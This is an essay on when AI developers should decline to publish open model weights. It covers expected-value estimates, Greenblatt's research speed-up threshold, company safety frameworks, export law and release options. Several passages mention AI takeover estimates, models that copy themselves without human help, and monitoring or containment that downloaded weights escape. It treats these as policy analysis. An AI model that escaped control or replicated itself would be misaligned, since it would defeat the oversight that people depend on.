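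Testing a model before release can be worth the delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of open access to a model does 10 units of good, and there is a 5% chance that the release helps rivals enough to do 150 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2.5 units on average, so it looks worthwhile. If the developer first spends three months on a test that would reveal the problem, and withholds the model if it does, it gives up a quarter of the year's good but avoids the harm, and the average rises to 0.95 × 7.5 ≈ 7.1.

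Real tests are less reliable than that. Delaying a release also gains little when another company is about to publish an equally good model, because rivals will soon have that one anyway. Someone still has to decide whether speeding up a rival is bad. Anthropic would see a faster Moonshot as a danger, while a startup that wants cheap models might welcome it.

### Greenblatt's threshold

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to identify which models should be withheld. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt expected open models with that ability to cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mainly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He still concluded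 that releasing them would probably do more good than harm.

Releasing the weights would help safety research by letting researchers outside the AI companies retrain the model however they like and study its internals. It would also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought both effects would lower the chance of AI systems taking over, which he put at roughly 30%.

The argument depends on how large that later danger is. Greenblatt expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, or about 1.6 billion. On those figures, a year of open access would prevent as many deaths as the 100,000 it causes if it reduced the later toll by one part in 16,000. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely would reach the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt accepts that the trade would probably make no sense if companies and governments were going to handle the later risks well. Open access would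 also help less if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

Greenblatt thinks the risks of open release probably start to outweigh the benefits once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Outsiders could then use an open model to advance AI capabilities in general. More speculatively, Greenblatt says open models might have the opposite effect by taking revenue from the biggest AI companies and so reducing their investment. In the estimate, that would slow the leader.

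The 1.5 is a guess about progress, whereas the formula for labor and compute gives research effort. In the earlier example, 1.95 times the effort made a rival's methods 4.9 times as efficient after a year instead of 3 times. Measured in years at the old pace, that is 1.45 times as much progress. The same conversion for the other examples, all with an elasticity of 0.83, gives:

| Rival's situation | Gain in research effort | Gain in first-year progress |
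|---|---|---|
| No AI before; the new model can do all the research | 1.95x | 1.45x |
| No AI before; people still do 40% of the research | 1.48x | 1.25x |
| Already has a model with half the labor per chip; both can do all the research | 1.25x | 1.12x |
| Already has such a model; people still do 40% with either | 1.04x | 1.02x |

None of these reaches 1.5x, and the last row most closely matches a laboratory that already uses today's open models. At a higher elasticity of 2, however, a rival that previously had no AI would make about 2.3 times as much progress in the first year.

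Greenblatt may instead have meant the speed-up at a leading laboratory with plenty of chips. For Anthropic's overall progress, the AI Futures Project used a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November. If methods and compute contribute equally, methods improved about 1.4 and 2.4 times as fast. The best open models are roughly as good as the models Anthropic's staff had in May or earlier. On this reading, those open models are near the threshold and Anthropic's internal models are well past it.

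The two readings can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. For a release decision, the better measure is what a rival gains beyond the models it already has. Greenblatt's figure can still signal that a developer should make the full estimate before publishing.

Greenblatt was much less sure that anyone should campaign against such releases. Open models are popular, so safety advocates would lose influence by fighting their supporters, and opposing fairly harmless releases to set a precedent seemed to him a poor use of that influence. He preferred to press companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about their models' dangers. He also guessed that large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish models past the threshold. This guess looks weaker now, since Chinese developers have kept publishing models a few months behind the best closed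 ones. If that continues, someone may publish a model in 2027 that is as good as Anthropic's current internal ones.

### What the companies have promised

The leading American companies have thresholds for AI research in their own safety policies. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two, one for accelerating research and one for automating it. The table gives Google DeepMind's levels as they stood in 2025.

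| Company | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI research automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress | Research into better security, full logging of AI development, alignment tests and an outside review |
| OpenAI (High) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |
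| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman AI researcher, or new model generations arriving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates AI progress, or can automate a whole research team | Stronger protection of the weights, strictest for automation |

None of these thresholds comes with an explicit ban on publishing weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind require security measures to prevent theft of the weights, which seems to imply a ban, because publishing the weights would defeat those measures. But the companies wrote these policies mainly for models they host themselves.

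Anthropic recommends that any developer past the threshold protect its weights roughly to RAND's fourth security level out of five, which should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. But it does not commit to following this recommendation itself if others don't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

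Anthropic's threshold is also much higher than Greenblatt's. In the policy's own example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which is three times its usual pace. At Greenblatt's 1.5x, efficiency would rise about fivefold, and overall progress would be only a quarter faster. An older Anthropic threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, was closer to Greenblatt's, and he thought it corresponded to somewhat more than 1.5x. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out.

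OpenAI's Critical level has drawn sharper criticism. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that progress could run at five times the normal rate for several months, producing about three years' worth of progress, before the rule applied. The post also objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of models, and that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 safety document with no outside evaluators. The other half of the definition, a superhuman researcher, is less open to the charge that the rule applies too late, because OpenAI could identify one before any acceleration. The post suggests halting when models can complete tasks that take a person two months. That would be clearer, but when METR tested Mythos Preview, it could barely measure performance on tasks that take a person 16 hours.

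Hacking offers a clearer example of what happens when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework also required a halt at the Critical level for hacking until the company had specified safeguards. In August 2026, its Astra model approached that level and OpenAI began rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the level and that it would release the model with stronger safeguards. That may be consistent with the old rule, which allowed work to resume once safeguards existed. The decision still suggests that a company will look for a way to release a valuable model, and the rewrite may also change the thresholds for AI research.

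The new safeguards also work only if OpenAI runs the model. They include extra monitoring, which Constantin reports adds about 20% to the computation. OpenAI's November outline, *Managing frontier AI risk*, likewise relies on containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and blocking misuse by customers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any of these safeguards.

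Fortune (2025) reported another exception in OpenAI's framework, under which the company might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This is consistent with counterfactual gain, since a model adds little if everyone already has its equal. But for a secret state project, access to a competitor's closed model is no substitute for having the weights. The exception could also let each release justify the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable.

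### A framework written for open weights

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, together with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. It is the most detailed attempt by an open-weight developer to say when not to publish. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, should stage or restrict the release of a yellow-zone model, and should not release a red-zone model until someone has evaluated it again.

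The framework is stricter than the American ones in some ways. Under it, developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could get out of it through fine-tuning, a description that fits a rival AI laboratory. They should also set lower thresholds than for a closed model, because nobody can monitor or withdraw the weights after release.

But the framework has no threshold of its own for AI research. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out systemic risks and loss of control (AI systems acting beyond human control), citing "no substantial evidence" that open release makes these worse than closed release does. It promises to add them if evidence appears. The red lines it borrows from an earlier Chinese framework do include loss of control, so a model could still be placed in the red zone for that reason.

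Nobody has shown that an open release sped up a rival's research, but this would be hard to show. Once the weights are out, as Tse and colleagues themselves stress, the developer can't see who uses them or for what, and a laboratory that gained a lot would have little reason to announce it. Z.ai also earns its reputation by publishing models. Anthropic's evidence that strong models speed up research came out only in October, and because of it, open-weight developers should at least add AI research to the risks they test for.

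### What the law reaches

The United States has tried to control the export of model weights only once, in a January 2025 rule on the closed models trained with the most compute. The rule did not cover published weights, just as American export law generally does not cover published information. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

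In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which it has since rescinded. Even if enforced, the rule would have required an American company to get a license before selling closed weights to a Chinese laboratory, but wouldn't have stopped the company from publishing them for anyone to download.

Chip controls still matter after a release because they limit how many copies a rival can run, by a factor of about 15 in the earlier comparison of H200s with B300s. The government can tighten them later, for example by cutting off a rival's access to rented chips, which gives it some influence over a model it can no longer recall. That influence is weaker against a rival that has stockpiled chips or can do its research with a small model.

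European law applies more directly to the developer. Tse and colleagues explain that under the EU AI Act's code of practice, the provider of an openly licensed model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that modifies the model enough can become the provider of the new version. In the United States, California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover internal use. But in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that neither state requires disclosures specific to automated research. An American developer can therefore publish a model without disclosing how much research it can do.

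### Proposals in Washington

Bills in Congress would change some of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers explain how they assess risk before using a model internally, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown they can materially speed up AI research without being told to. Under both bills, the government would learn more about the leading developer than about anyone who downloads a model.

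Some proposals go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, three major proposals as of early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models. One of the three, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. None of these proposals is law. The government would have to use such a power on an open model before it is published, because copies already downloaded would still work after a later order.

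American law also can't stop a Chinese company from publishing in China, where most of the leading open models come from. A restriction on American developers would matter mainly because their best models are stronger than anything now available to download. Beijing could do more to restrict Chinese models, and it has reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

Nvidia led an industry letter supporting open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Fist and colleagues describe the letter as arguing from the value of open science, but they point out that publishing weights and publishing research are separate questions, as the spread of the training method GRPO showed. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the spread of open models because it sells the chips people need to run them.

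In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Fist and colleagues identify three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that being able to slow it down is a good response. They find some empirical support for the first claim and think the other two rest on arguments that are hard to test but impossible to dismiss.

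Fist and colleagues propose a conditional version of pacing. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, defenses against AI misuse, or wider use of existing models. They argue that progress could still be much faster than today, and that without a plan, politicians might react to an accident with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centers.

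An open release makes pacing harder, because people who download the model can continue the research that the leader has agreed to slow. In the earlier calculation based on Gan's model, a release cut the time a follower needed to catch up with a paused leader from 12 months to between 9 and 11. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid penalizing more cautious companies and countries, so a pacing agreement would need to cover releases too. Yet none of their 23 headline recommendations would restrict publishing weights. They recommend limiting rivals in other ways, by protecting weights from theft, closing gaps in chip controls and making it harder to train on American models' outputs.

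### What openness is good for

The case for publishing is strong for most models. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, look for hidden flaws and study how a model works inside, which a hosted service rarely allows. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt an open model to protect their systems, organizations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people can train it in languages that large companies neglect. Other companies can host the model and compete on price.

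Openness may also limit the power of a few companies. Fist and colleagues worry that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company keeps for itself and those the public can use, giving the company great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. Releasing the leader's model narrows that gap. In the earlier example, it cut the leader's advantage in research effort from 18.7 times to 9.6 times. Someone who fears domination by one company would see this as the main reason to publish.

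The shortage of chips limits this benefit as much as it limits the danger, though, because the leader still does almost ten times as much research. It is therefore inconsistent to argue both that a release can't help rivals because they lack chips and that it will let them end the leader's dominance of AI research. Price competition is a safer argument for release, because hosting a finished model takes far fewer chips than developing the next one.

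### Choosing how to release

A developer can choose among several kinds of release, and they affect different steps of the estimate:

| Option | Effect on the estimate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish weights and a full report | Rivals get all the labor and insight | Nobody can reverse it |
| Publish later | Less time before the rival would have had an equal model anyway | The benefits come later too |
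| Host the model for vetted users | The developer decides who gets the labor | Users depend on the developer, which can see their work |
| Publish a smaller model | Less capable, but a rival can run more copies | May suit a rival short of chips |
| Publish weights without technical details | Less insight, same labor | Outsiders can't check or reproduce the training |

Suppose again that an equal model will arrive in four months and that the release raises the rival's effort by 25%. Publishing now puts the rival 0.8 months ahead, and waiting three months reduces that to 0.2 months. Waiting also cuts users' extra access from four months to one, so the benefits shrink in the same proportion as the harm. A delay is therefore worth most if the developer uses it to run tests or defenders use it to prepare.

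Vetting customers matters because hosting a model without it may help a rival more than publishing the weights would. A rich laboratory short of chips could buy AI labor and keep all its own chips for experiments, which in the earlier example was slightly better than running the model itself. Z.ai combined vetting with delay for GLM-5.3. It let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time, but any rival could download the model once the weights were published.

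Releasing a smaller model can be a poor way to limit this risk. The small fine-tuned Qwen model nearly matched Kimi K3 on PostTrainBench, and a rival could run it on chips that run K3 poorly. Before publishing a small model for safety's sake, a developer should fine-tune it for research and count how many copies a modest cluster could run.

Removing the dangerous skill from the weights would be better still. Tse and colleagues report that filtering hazardous material out of the training data is one of the most durable defenses and doesn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks. That works for knowledge of viruses, which few customers need. But AI research consists largely of programming, statistics and reasoning, so removing those skills would ruin the product. Researchers have also tried training selected skills into separate modules that a developer could leave out of the release, but they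 have done this only with small models. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on authorized chips would directly limit the number of copies, but nobody has made this work for a leading model.

If a company releases a model but withholds the technical details, a rival still gets just as much AI research labor and can still see the model's architecture. Withholding the details can protect training methods, which may be worth more than the extra labor to a rival that already has plenty of researchers. Fist and colleagues think companies can safely share much more about general trends, since most leading laboratories in the US and China probably know them already, but they make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

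A developer can also combine these options. One that mainly wants to support safety research could give selected outside researchers the weights under contract, host the model for vetted customers, and publish the weights once someone else has released an equally good open model. By then the release would give rivals almost no extra labor, though it could still show them a new design.
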